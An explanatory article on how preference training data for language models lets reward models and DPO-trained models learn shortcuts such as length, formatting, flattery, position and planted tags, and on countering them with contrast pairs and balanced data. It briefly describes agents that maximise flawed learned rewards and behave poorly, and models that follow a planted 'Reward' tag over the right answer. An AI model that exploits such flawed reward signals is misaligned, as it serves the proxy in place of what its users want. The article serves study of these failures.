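# Designing preference training data that defeats shortcut solutions

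## What a shortcut is in preference data

Preference training is a stage in making a language model (a program that learns to predict text and can then produce it). Developers collect pairs of responses to the same request, with the better one labeled, and train the model on the comparisons. The method is popular partly because people find it easier to choose between two answers than to write an ideal one. But winning answers also tend to differ from losing ones in ways that have little to do with quality, such as being longer or agreeing more warmly with the user. A model can get most of the comparisons right by learning to favor one of these traits, and researchers call such a rule a shortcut. Some remedies change the training algorithm, while others edit, reverse, balance or reweight the pairs so that the shortcut no longer works.

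### From comparisons to scores

A preference pair consists of a prompt, two responses and a label marking the winner. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how these pairs are usually collected. A language model that has already learned from good demonstrations generates two responses to each prompt, and human labellers choose the one they prefer. The label records which response won, but not why or by how much.

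A reward model turns these labels into scores. It takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns a number $r(x,y)$. The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

The left side is the probability that a labeller prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$, and $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The difference between the two scores is the margin. Training looks for scores that make the recorded winners probable, which means minimising the average over all pairs of

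$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

with $y_w$ for the winner and $y_l$ for the loser.

Suppose the prompt asks for the capital of Australia. One response is the single word "Canberra" and the other is a fluent paragraph about Sydney. The reward model scores them 1.2 and 0.4, a margin of 0.8, which gives Canberra a 0.69 probability of winning. The loss is 0.37 if the labeller picks Canberra and 1.17 if the labeller picks Sydney. The gradient with respect to the margin is more than twice as large in the second case, because its size is one minus the probability the model gave to the response the labeller picked. Adding the same amount to both scores changes none of these figures, so the model can learn from a pair only through what differs between the responses, and they usually differ in much more than what the labeller cared about.

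In the older pipeline, developers then train the language model by reinforcement learning to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues start from the fact that the best language model under that penalised objective has a known formula, and they solve the formula for the reward. The reward comes out as a log-ratio of probabilities plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term drops out of any comparison between two responses to the same prompt. Putting the result into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

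$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(s(y_w) - s(y_l)\big), \qquad s(y) = \beta\,\big[\log p(y \mid x) - \log p_0(y \mid x)\big]$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to a response, $p_0$ is the probability under a frozen reference copy, and $\beta$ sets how closely the model must stay to that copy. The quantity $s(y)$, computed from these probabilities, replaces the reward model's score. In the Australian pair, suppose that $\beta = 0.1$ and that training has raised the log-probability of "Canberra" by 2 and lowered that of the Sydney paragraph by 3. The difference between these changes is 5, so the margin is 0.5, the implied probability is 0.62 and the loss is 0.47. The loss has the same form as before, so DPO is open to the same shortcuts as a reward model.

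### One response at a time, or both at once

The reward model above is called pointwise because it scores each response alone. A pairwise model reads the prompt and both responses together and picks one. In *RRM*, Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024) give the model the context, response A and response B, in that order, and take the probability that it answers "A" as its estimate of the preference. They chose this design because it performed better. It is also more flexible, since it can represent any Bradley–Terry model as well as other preference patterns. But it takes more compute to run. According to *Think Before You Score* (2026), a paper on reward models for image generation, comparing every pair among G candidates takes G(G−1)/2 comparisons, so 16 candidates need 120 comparisons, against 16 scores with a pointwise model.

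Only a pairwise model can have a position shortcut. A pointwise model scores each response without seeing the other, so swapping the two responses only flips the sign of the margin. *J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) therefore describes its pointwise judge as consistent by design. The same holds for DPO, which computes a separate log-ratio for each response. In a pairwise model, though, the slot is part of the input. If winners are in slot A more often than in slot B, a model can beat chance by always answering "A", and *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (2025) reports that a model can also have a preference for one slot from pretraining.

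Average accuracy can hide position bias. A judge that changes its verdict when the order changes is right once and wrong once, so such a pair contributes exactly 50%, as *Think Before You Score* notes. An average of 75% over both orders could therefore come from a judge that decides three quarters of the pairs correctly in both orders and the rest incorrectly in both, or from one that decides half the pairs correctly in both orders and chooses by position on the other half.

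### Intended features, spurious features and the 80% rule

Liu and colleagues give the simplest case of a shortcut. If the longer response wins in 80% of pairs, a reward model can reach 80% accuracy by counting tokens, the word fragments in which language models process text, without reading the prompt. On the Australian pair, such a model picks Sydney. This shortcut also lowers the training loss. A model that gives every pair even odds has an average loss of 0.69. If its only rule is instead to score the longer response 1.39 points above the shorter one, it gives the longer response an 80% chance of winning, and the average loss falls to 0.50.

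Naming the right city is an intended feature, a property that determines which response is better. Length is a spurious feature here because it goes with the winner in the training data without making the response better. A shortcut is a rule that rests on spurious features and still scores well on the training data. It also scores well on fresh data from the same source, which separates it from ordinary overfitting, as Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) explain in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In training, the stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but fell to chance when location no longer predicted the answer. It had learned to use location instead of shape, and the training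 pictures gave no basis for choosing between the two rules because both fitted every picture. The counting rule would likewise score well on fresh data from the same source, but it would drop to 20% on a test set in which the shorter response is better in 80% of pairs.

For preference data the idea has a compact algebraic form. Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, treat a model's log-probabilities as a weighted sum of features, up to a normalising term. DPO then becomes logistic regression on the feature differences between winner and loser. Moya, Matlia and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Tie Learning*, write the resulting margin as

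$$\beta\left(\tilde\theta_c^\top \Delta\phi_c + \tilde\theta_s^\top \Delta\phi_s\right)$$

where $\Delta\phi_c$ and $\Delta\phi_s$ are the differences in intended and spurious features, and the $\tilde\theta$ terms are the weights that training has added to each. Only the first part reflects the preference. The loss depends on the sum, so wherever length and quality point the same way, weight on length lowers it just as weight on quality would. The labels in all of this can be perfectly correct.

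Deciding which features count as spurious is harder than the algebra suggests. The paper on spurious correlation learning assumes that human preferences stay the same when spurious features change and the intended ones do not. Yet its own example is annotators who prefer longer or more formal answers of equal content, which, taken literally, breaks the assumption. The paper resolves this by calling a feature spurious if it should not guide the model later, whether or not it swayed the annotators. Whoever builds the data therefore has to decide which features are spurious, and that decision is awkward for formatting. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined 2,500 pairs from a widely used training set for reward models. When only one response in a pair had list-style formatting, annotators chose that response 65.5% of the time. Some of those lists presumably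 helped the reader and some were decoration, but the preference label is the same in both cases.

Liu and colleagues instead distinguish quality that depends on the prompt from artifacts that are in the responses regardless of the prompt. A designer can look for such artifacts by pairing responses with an unrelated prompt. But some shortcuts also depend on the prompt. Flattery often means agreeing with what the user has just said, so a model must read the prompt to exploit it. Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) illustrate this in *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* with a case where the preferred responses in training mostly agree with the user, so the reward model learns to reward agreement and then misranks pairs in which the better answer disagrees.

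### What language-inference research had already found

Researchers studying language understanding encountered the problem in natural language inference, a task in which a model must decide whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), contradicts it or does neither. For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers saw a photo caption as the premise and wrote one hypothesis of each type.

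Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It got 67.0% right, compared with 34.3% for always giving the most common label, though the task should be nearly impossible without the premise. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a successor dataset with more genres, it got 53.9% and 52.3%, against about 35%. The crowd workers' wording had given clues to the labels. To write a contradiction, they often added a word like "nobody" or "never". To write something that followed from the premise, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". For neutral sentences, they added a reason or a purpose, which probably helped to make those sentences longer.

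Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same kind of check on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them, with 69.0% accuracy on SNLI, and on one dataset it beat the best published result. A model trained without a necessary part of the input is called a partial-input baseline. The equivalent for preference data is a reward model that never sees the prompt. An above-chance score is weaker evidence of a flaw in preference data than in inference datasets, because some answers are bad whatever the prompt was.

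*Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that hypothesis-only classifiers also succeed on data written by language models, so replacing human writers has not removed these cues. Deleting the easy examples doesn't remove them either. Gururangan and colleagues point out that removing every contradiction containing the word "no" makes the word a signal for the other two labels. They thought it better to balance such cues across the labels.

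A partial-input baseline shows that a shortcut is available. Whether a model with the full input takes it is a separate matter, and McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, built a test called HANS to find out. They suspected three rules:

- Lexical overlap: the premise implies any hypothesis made of its own words. This rule wrongly takes "The doctors visited the lawyer" to imply "The lawyer visited the doctors".
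- Subsequence: the premise implies any unbroken run of its words, so "The senator near the lawyer danced" would imply "The lawyer danced".
- Constituent: the premise implies any complete grammatical unit inside it, so "If the actor slept, the judge saw the artist" would imply "The actor slept".

For each rule, HANS has five sentence templates on which the rule gives the right answer and five on which it fails, with 1,000 examples generated from each template, or 30,000 in all. The sentences are plausible and use verbs that were common in the training data, so that odd vocabulary could not explain a failure. BERT, then a leading language model, scored 84% on the ordinary MultiNLI test after being trained on MultiNLI. On HANS, it scored 95% or more where the rules gave the right answer, but where they failed it scored only 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent.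 Guessing would give 50%, so scores this low suggest that the model was consistently applying a rule.

The training data, MultiNLI, had encouraged the overlap rule, with 2,158 examples that supported it and 261 that contradicted it. Of those 261, 133 had a negation only in the premise, so a model could learn a second shortcut for them ("negation in the premise means contradiction") without giving up the first. McCoy and colleagues then added 30,000 new examples built on the HANS templates, about 8% of the size of the original training set. BERT's score rose to roughly 100% on every part of HANS, and its accuracy on the ordinary test did not fall.

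In one run with some templates held back, however, the added data included passive premises that did not imply their hypothesis but none that did. BERT then scored 0% on passive premises that did imply their hypothesis. The new data had weakened one shortcut but had probably taught BERT another, that a passive premise means "does not follow".

Small models still have trouble with HANS. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) reports a score of 52.3% for Gemma 3 1B, a one-billion-parameter model from Google. The baseline models in *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (2025) answered "entailment" on 94.7% of HANS examples, although it is the correct label for only half of them.

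### The common shortcuts and what answers them

Several cues recur as shortcuts in preference data. Bharadwaj and colleagues studied five of them using matched answers to the same question, one plain and one exaggerated in a single respect. They countered these shortcuts by adding pairs in which the exaggerated answer loses. Pairwise models can also use position, the order in which the two answers appear. Another cue is visible metadata, which is any detail shown beside an option that happens to correlate with the option's quality. In a hotel-choice experiment described in *Tie training can make DPO/RLHF trained AIs generalize better*, better-rated hotels had characteristic street numbers in the training set, and a model trained with ordinary DPO performed poorly once street numbers no longer matched ratings.

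| Shortcut | What the model rewards | Change to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Length | More words for the same content | Let the longer response lose as often as it wins; add padded rewrites as losers |
| Formatting | Lists and headings where prose would do | Pair the same content with and without the formatting, as a tie or with the needless list as loser |
| Flattery | Praise for the user or agreement with the user's view | Add rewrites with extra agreement as losers |
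| Jargon | Technical terms that add nothing | Set plain wording against a jargon-heavy rewrite, with the plain one as winner |
| Vagueness | Many broad claims in place of a few specific ones | Set a specific answer against a vague rewrite, with the specific one as winner |
| Position | The first slot, or the second | Show every pair in both orders and move the label with the response |
| Visible metadata | A detail such as a street number | Add ties that differ only in that detail, with each side labelled winner equally often |

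## Why more correct labels do not remove a shortcut

A shortcut can rest on correct labels, and new pairs from the same source will support it just as the old ones did. Collecting more pairs and checking their labels more carefully helps only against annotators' mistakes and chance patterns in a small sample. In *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, Moya and colleagues worked out how much weight a model puts on a spurious feature when it has unlimited data, so that such chance patterns play no part.

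### Two routes to spurious weight

Their analysis keeps the simplification from the previous section, in which the DPO margin is a weighted sum of feature differences, written here as $\beta\theta^\top\Delta\phi$. Each pair pulls the weights $\theta$ towards its own $\Delta\phi$ with a strength proportional to $1-\sigma(\beta\theta^\top\Delta\phi)$, which is one minus the winner's predicted probability. For a small margin $z$ this strength is close to $\tfrac12 - \tfrac z4$, with an error below 0.02 for margins up to 1. Putting in that straight line and averaging over all pairs gives the gradient of the loss:

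$$\nabla L \approx -\frac{\beta}{2}\,\mu + \frac{\beta^2}{4}\,\Sigma\theta$$

Training settles where the gradient is zero, which is where

$$\Sigma\theta = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mu$$

The vector $\mu$ is the winners' average lead in each feature. The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the second moments, meaning the average square of each feature difference and the average product of every two differences. With one intended feature $c$ and one spurious feature $s$, the spurious weight comes out as

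$$\theta_s = \frac{2}{\beta}\cdot\frac{\Sigma_{cc}\,\mu_s - \Sigma_{sc}\,\mu_c}{\Sigma_{cc}\Sigma_{ss} - \Sigma_{sc}^2}$$

Moya and colleagues use "mean bias" for a non-zero $\mu_s$, where winners have more of the spurious feature on average. They use "correlation leakage" for a non-zero $\Sigma_{sc}$, where a response with more of the intended feature than the other response in its pair also tends to have more, or less, of the spurious one. Their theorem states that if either is present, and no feature is an exact combination of the others, the spurious weight is "generically" not zero.

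Some numbers make this easier to see. Set $\beta = 1$, let both squares average 1 and the product average 0.8, and let winners lead by 0.5 in the intended feature. The weights then depend on how far winners lead in the spurious feature, say length:

| Winners' average lead in length | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.78 | −2.22 |
| 0.4 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.56 |

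With a lead of 0.5, the model gives length as much weight as quality. With a lead of 0.4, it gives length no weight, because mean bias contributes +2.22 and leakage contributes −2.22. Leakage, the correlation term, lowers the weight on length when longer answers are usually better, although its name suggests the opposite. Quality alone predicts that winners will be longer by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, so length gets weight only when the lead is above or below 0.4.

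In the row with a lead of 0, winners and losers have the same average length, although better answers are usually longer. Shorter answers must therefore be winning when quality is equal, so the model learns to penalise length. Balancing a dataset by average length risks the same result. The weights in this row are too large for the approximation to be accurate, so only their signs matter.

### When the spurious weight vanishes

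A good deal hangs on the word "generically". It means outside a set of cases so thin that a random choice of $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ would almost never land in it. The proof identifies the exception as exact cancellation between mean bias and leakage, which happens when

$$\mu_s = \Sigma_{sc}\,\Sigma_{cc}^{-1}\,\mu_c$$

In the example this is a lead of exactly 0.4. The annotators' choices produce $\mu$, and one ordinary way of choosing satisfies the equation, so an exact match is more likely than it would be if $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ were drawn at random.

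Suppose annotators follow a Bradley–Terry model of the intended features alone, with weights $w$. Let $D$ be the feature difference between two responses before anyone has labelled them. The label only decides whether $\Delta\phi$ is $+D$ or $-D$. A product of two differences is the same either way, so $\Sigma$ does not depend on the labels. The average lead does. Given $D$, the expected sign is $2\sigma(\beta w^\top D_c) - 1$, which is about $\tfrac{\beta}{2} w^\top D_c$ for small margins. Averaging over pairs gives

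$$\mu_c \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\Sigma_{cc}\,w, \qquad \mu_s \approx \frac{\beta}{2}\,\Sigma_{sc}\,w$$

and eliminating $w$ leaves the cancellation condition. The solution puts $w$ on the intended features and zero on the spurious ones.

This result also holds without the approximation. If the labels follow a logistic model of the features it receives, logistic regression recovers the true weights given enough data, and here the true weight on length is zero. More data therefore removes the shortcut for labels of this kind, however strongly length and quality are correlated, as long as the correlation is not perfect. Moya and colleagues assume that annotators' preferences ignore spurious features, which comes close to assuming this exception. However, their theorem takes $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ as given and does not require Bradley–Terry annotators. It gives a condition to check in a dataset,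 but does not prove that every correlated feature becomes a shortcut.

Even in the exceptional case, the shortcut can take a long time to go away. In the example with a lead of 0.4, when training starts from zero weights and follows the gradient, the weight on length first climbs to 0.34, by which time the weight on quality has reached 0.58. The weight on length then declines, but it doesn't fall to 0.10 until nearly six times as far into training as the peak. The model moves nine times faster in the direction where both weights grow together than in the direction that separates them. A run that passes over its data once or twice could easily stop near the peak.

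Moya and colleagues ran an experiment of this type with five intended features, five spurious features, and 10,000 pairs labeled by a Bradley–Terry model that used only the intended features. Over 15,000 steps, the spurious weight overshot the value given by the linear formula, then drifted down but ended above it. They attribute the gap to margins that had grown too large for the linear approximation to hold. Slow decay would also leave the weight above that value when training stopped.

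Another of their linear experiments is harder to reconcile with the argument. Its listed settings also draw the labels from the intended features alone, yet accuracy stayed just below 50% with up to 50,000 training pairs when the test set reversed the spurious features. An unrestricted fit to such labels should have put almost no weight on those features. The experiment did cap the overall size of the weights, which favours spreading weight over correlated features, but the cap alone seems unlikely to push accuracy below chance.

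### What breaks the condition in real data

Probably the most important cause is that a model cannot observe quality directly. Suppose the labels depend only on true quality, and the intended feature and length each equal quality plus independent noise. Length then carries information about quality that the intended feature lacks, so the best available predictor uses both. This setup produces the averages in the bottom row of the table if the quality difference has a variance of 0.8 and each feature's noise has a variance of 0.2. Length gets half the weight there even though no annotator cares about it. A reward model that grades long proofs is in much the same position, since it judges correctness imperfectly but can measure length exactly.

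Annotators may also like length for its own sake. The responses they choose are then longer than quality alone would predict, and a model trained on their choices learns the same preference. One could call these labels incorrect, but asking more annotators will not help if they share that preference.

Non-linear effects are a subtler cause of shortcuts. The benefit of adding another example to an answer may level off after two or three, or may depend on what the user asked. A model that can only add up features can't capture this, so it gives weight to any spurious feature that correlates with the part it misses.

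Evidence that such problems persist with large datasets predates DPO. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) describes reward functions learned from preferences on three benchmark tasks. These functions had high test accuracy, but agents trained to maximise them behaved poorly, even with large amounts of preference data. The factors the paper examines overlap with those above: irrelevant "distractor" features, the reward model's capacity, noise in the preferences, and states that the model can only partly observe.

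In Moya and colleagues' neural-network experiment, a hidden quality score determined the labels. Ten intended features tracked this score with noise of scale 1. Ten spurious features also tracked it, as did an extra shortcut signal with noise of only 0.15. A fixed random network scrambled all of these into a single input, from which a three-layer network learned to score responses. In the test set, the spurious correlations were reversed. Test accuracy was about 25% after 2,000 training pairs and still about 25% after 128,000, compared with 50% for guessing. This is a severe test, because the shortcut signal measured quality more precisely than any intended feature. More pairs from the same source could only add evidence that the signal predicted the labels.

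Moya and colleagues split the shortfall at deployment into an estimation term, which shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of pairs, and a shift term, which more data does not reduce. The shift term does harm only if the spurious feature's relation to quality changes after training. In the bottom row of the table, the average margin is 0.56, and half of it comes from length. If length no longer correlates with which response wins, the average margin falls to 0.28 and length acts as noise. If the correlation reverses, length's contribution cancels the other half and the average margin is zero.

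They found the same pattern when they trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, with DPO on 5,000 hotel comparisons. A formula based on price, distance, star rating and relevant amenities decided which hotel was better. Details such as building age and lobby size were not part of the formula but correlated almost perfectly with its result. The trained model picked the better hotel 92% of the time on pairs like those in training, 74% when the irrelevant details were uninformative and 64% when they favored the worse hotel. They tested only one amount of ordinary training data, so this result does not show what more data would do. The text contained everything needed to find the better hotel, so missing information cannot explain the errors. The model may have relied on the irrelevant details simply because they were easier to use.

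### A tag that always marks the right answer

The algebra above assumes that the intended and spurious features do not always vary together. When they do, $\Sigma$ has no inverse and the equation has many solutions. Moya and colleagues give a small example with three kinds of comparison. The spurious feature differs in only one of them, and in that one an intended feature differs by the same amount. More samples of these comparisons determine the sum of the two features' weights, but not how that sum is divided between them.

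Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, tested whether language models learn a shortcut even when every training label is correct. They took 8,000 questions from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice dataset, and wrote "(Reward: 5)" beside the correct option and "(Reward: 0)" beside each of the others. They then fine-tuned three open models with 8 or 9 billion parameters (Qwen3, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1) to give the correct letter. At test time they moved the "(Reward: 5)" tag to a wrong option, and the models chose that option on 97–100% of questions. Models trained on the same task without tags chose it on 12–16%.

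The meaning of the tag hardly mattered in training. "Score", "Temperature" and the nonsense word "Florp" produced the same result as "Reward". When Jia and Wu removed the tags altogether, the models still averaged 72–78% accuracy, between 2 and 8 percentage points below models trained without tags. An ordinary test, which has no tags, would therefore have found little wrong. (Moving the tag is the check that exposes the dependence; the section on testing returns to it.)

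Correct examples without the tag did not undo what the tagged examples had taught. In one set of runs, only 61 of the 6,000 training examples (about 1%) had tags, and the rest were ordinary correct examples. Accuracy with a misplaced tag was only 48% for Gemma and 50% for Qwen3, compared with 82% and 67% in runs without any tagged examples. When 10% of the training examples had tags, accuracy with a misplaced tag was 8% for Gemma and 10% for Qwen3. The untagged examples taught the task, but they included no case in which the tag was wrong. Including an instruction to ignore the tag in every training example failed for the same reason. Models still followed the tag on more than 99% of test questions because it had always been right in training.

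Jia and Wu then varied how reliable the tag was. It marked the correct option with probability $p$ and a random wrong one otherwise, while the training answer was always correct. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, Qwen3 followed a misplaced tag 5.3% of the time after training at $p = 0.5$ and 94.6% of the time after training at $p = 1$. Its accuracy without tags fell only from 91.0% to 86.0%. They also ran a finer sweep on a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. In the fitted curves, the rise reached its halfway point at a reliability of about 0.86 to 0.94, depending on the model. So models could still follow the tag on many questions after training on data where it was wrong in one example out of twenty.

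On the mathematics problems, however, accuracy without tags dropped from 81–87% at $p = 0.5$ to 32–41% at $p = 1$, so an ordinary test would have revealed the damage. Jia and Wu do not explain this difference, because the GSM8K and CommonsenseQA experiments also used different prompt formats and training settings.

Preference training did not prevent the problem. Jia and Wu trained Qwen3 with DPO on the tagged CommonsenseQA questions, with the correct letter as the winner and a random wrong letter as the loser. The trained models tended to reason at length and run out of the eight allowed tokens before answering, so Jia and Wu compared the scores that the models assigned to each option letter instead. When the tag marked a wrong option, that option's letter scored highest on 81% of questions at $\beta = 0.05$ and on 62% at $\beta = 0.1$, compared with 99% for supervised fine-tuning. At $\beta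 = 0.5$ the letter A always scored highest, with or without tags, so that setting gives no information about the shortcut. The fall from 81% to 62% is weak evidence that staying closer to the original model helps, because the scores at $\beta = 0.1$ already strongly favored A without any tag. The learning rate for DPO was also a tenth of the rate for supervised fine-tuning.

As a control, Jia and Wu tuned a Qwen3 model on general instructions with no tagged examples, and it still followed a misplaced "Reward" tag in 60% of its answers. Some of the tendency may therefore exist before tagged training, and ordinary question-answering training may suppress it.

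### Supervised tuning, DPO and KTO compared

Switching training methods might remove a shortcut if the loss function mattered more than the data. Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, compared supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with DPO and with KTO, a method that learns from single responses marked good or bad. They planted an artificial pattern in either 10% or 90% of the training examples for Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, then measured accuracy on a wider range of questions. The table gives some of their results, averaged over the three model sizes, with accuracy at 10% contamination first and at 90% second.

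| Task and planted pattern | SFT | DPO | KTO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: correct solutions contain a set word | 55.1 → 56.7 | 77.5 → 78.1 | 80.2 → 80.7 |
| Mathematics: correct answers all lie between 1 and 5 | 53.8 → 64.3 | 78.7 → 77.9 | 80.0 → 75.1 |
| Document questions: correct answers contain a date | 39.9 → 42.3 | 31.1 → 30.2 | 30.4 → 31.7 |
| Document questions: correct answers come late in the text | 43.9 → 32.0 | 30.5 → 30.1 | 30.2 → 29.0 |
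| Document questions: preferred answers all read "no answer" | 46.5 → 10.8 | 30.9 → 28.4 | 30.7 → 20.0 |

No method is best throughout. DPO changes least between the two levels, but it also starts well below SFT on the document questions. It may be stable partly because it changed the model so little, since SFT's learning rate was nearly seven times DPO's. The flat rows call for caution mainly because Shuieh and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary questions and did not test questions where the planted pattern conflicts with the right answer. Jia and Wu's tagged models would also have looked fine on such a test.

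### Exceptions that a reward model memorises

Large preference datasets are rarely as uniform as the tagged questions, and they contain many pairs in which the shorter answer wins. In the linear analysis, every such pair corrects the model by reducing the weight on length. A network with a billion parameters can instead memorize these pairs as individual exceptions and continue to rely on length elsewhere.

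Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, measured how often this happens. For each pair, they compared the probability that a reward model gives to the correct ranking with and without that pair in its training data. The difference is called counterfactual memorisation. If the probability is 0.9 with the pair and 0.3 without it, the score is 0.6. They trained the same one-billion-parameter reward model on 25 random subsets of each of two human preference datasets, PRISM (about 58,000 pairs) and Community (about 137,000), so that each pair was in 20 subsets and absent from 5.

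On unseen pairs, the models favoured responses that were longer, more complex or complied with the request. When the better response broke these rules, they ranked the pair correctly mainly if they had trained on it. In PRISM, the pairs that models ranked well after training on them but poorly otherwise typically had a very short winner, sometimes a single word, like "Canberra" in the earlier example. Once a model has memorised such a pair, the pair's margin is large and it barely changes the weights, which would explain how a model can train on a dataset full of counterexamples and still follow the rule on new pairs.

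The reward models also picked up traces of how the datasets were made. PRISM contains responses from 21 language models, and the reward models learned to associate the style of particular language models with winning. In Community, they did worse on unseen pairs from participants with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found no difference in those participants' English or choice of topics, but nearly all of those participants had joined in a second wave of recruitment. More pairs from the same 21 models or the same recruitment waves would contain the same traces.

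Pairs whose winner people had rated far above the loser showed the strongest signs of memorisation, although ideally a model would get these right from general rules and memorise only the close calls. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that widening the margin on easy pairs is a safe way to lower the loss. For PRISM, part of this pattern may come from their set-up, because the training objective there included the size of the rating gap. They describe all their results as associations, and the individual scores are noisy because each pair had only five held-out runs.

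### Which rule a model learns first

According to the simplicity bias hypothesis, networks tend to learn simple rules before complicated ones, so a model that can lower its loss with a shortcut, such as copying a tag or counting words, will do so before it learns to solve the problem. This alone would affect only the order of learning. The shortcut persists because of what happens to the gradient afterwards.

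At the start the model gives every winner even odds, so every pair pulls with a strength of 0.5. Suppose the model then learns a cue that favours the winner in a share $r$ of pairs, and gives the response with the cue a probability of $r$. The pairs that fit the cue now pull with a strength of $1-r$ and the exceptions with $r$, so the average pull is $2r(1-r)$. This is the pull left for learning an intended feature that always favours the winner. It is 0.32 for a cue that is right in 80% of pairs, 0.095 at 95% and 0.02 at 99%. If the cue is always right, the pull keeps shrinking towards zero as training continues. Moya and colleagues mention earlier theoretical work on this effect, called gradient starvation.

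The hypothesis would fit the fall in GSM8K accuracy if those models still had much to learn about the task when they started relying on the tag. But Jia and Wu present simplicity bias only as one possible explanation, because they did not measure how complex either rule is for the model. Their reliability curves fit another explanation equally well, which is that the model relies on whichever signal is more accurate. After training at $p = 0.5$, the models solved 81–87% of the GSM8K problems without the tag, and they began to rely substantially on the tag when its reliability reached about 0.86 to 0.94. That is roughly where the tag becomes more accurate than the model's own working, so a model that used the more accurate signal would switch at about the same point, whichever rule was simpler.

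The two accounts predict different effects of longer training. If the model relies on the shortcut only because it learns it first, and the data contain enough varied exceptions, the shortcut should fade as training continues, as the weight on length does in the example with a lead of 0.4. If the cue provides information about quality that the model cannot work out for itself, the shortcut will remain at the optimum, and removing it requires pairs in which the cue disagrees with the label or makes no difference.

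## Small edits that change which response is better

A contrast pair is two examples that differ by a small edit that changes the correct label. In preference data, the examples can be two responses to the same prompt, with the better one marked as preferred. If the edit changes only the intended feature, both responses have the same length, tone and layout, so these can't be used to tell them apart.

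### Building a pair

The procedure has five steps:

1. Start from an existing response to the prompt.
2. Change one intended property. Swap a true fact for a false one, for example, or break one step of the reasoning.
3. Leave the length, formatting and tone alone.
4. Label the original as the winner. If the edit repaired a fault, label the edited version as the winner instead.
5. Have someone other than the editor confirm that the label is right and that nothing else changed.

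Suppose a prompt asks for the average speed of a car that covers 150 kilometres in 2.5 hours. A correct response is "Speed is distance divided by time, and 150 ÷ 2.5 = 60, so the car averages 60 km/h." The edited version replaces both 60s with 75. The two responses have the same length, layout and tone, so a reward model that scores only length, politeness or the style of a particular language model gives them equal scores. Its loss on this pair stays at 0.69 until it learns to distinguish a correct division from an incorrect one.

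An edit can still introduce a cue. If correct answers in the dataset are mostly round numbers and wrong ones are not, a model can prefer 60 without doing the division. If editors only damage good responses, the edited version always loses, so a model can learn to reject any response that shows traces of editing. Repairing bad responses as often as damaging good ones removes this cue.

The two responses in a contrast pair are the same length, so the pair affects the model's weight on length only indirectly, through the weight on quality. In the earlier linear example, the model gave quality and length a weight of 0.56 each. The next table shows the weights from the same approximation after replacing some of those pairs with contrast pairs in which the winner leads by 1 in quality.

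| Share of contrast pairs | Weight on quality | Weight on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.56 | 0.56 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 25% | 1.25 | 0 |
| 50% | 1.62 | −0.29 |

The contrast pairs raise the weight on quality. Better responses in the ordinary pairs are usually longer, so the higher weight on quality explains more of the longer responses' wins and less is left for length to explain. At 50%, the model overcorrects and slightly penalises length, although the approximation is rough for weights this large.

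### Edits for training and edits for testing

In *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019) used such edits to make training data for classifiers. They paid crowd workers to reverse the sentiment of 2,500 film reviews while keeping the text coherent and making no unnecessary changes. One worker changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of three stars to eight. For SNLI, the caption-based inference dataset, workers rewrote either the premise or the hypothesis to produce each of the other two labels. Three other workers checked every result, and the researchers discarded about 9% of the data. The whole collection cost $10,778.

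The edits work by putting the same irrelevant words under both labels. Someone who turns a negative horror review into a positive one has no reason to remove the word "horror", so it appears once with each label and doesn't help predict either. A linear classifier trained on about 1,700 original reviews got 80.0% right on original test reviews but 51.0%, about chance, on edited ones. After training on the originals and their edited versions together, it got 83.7% right on the original test reviews and 87.3% on the edited ones.

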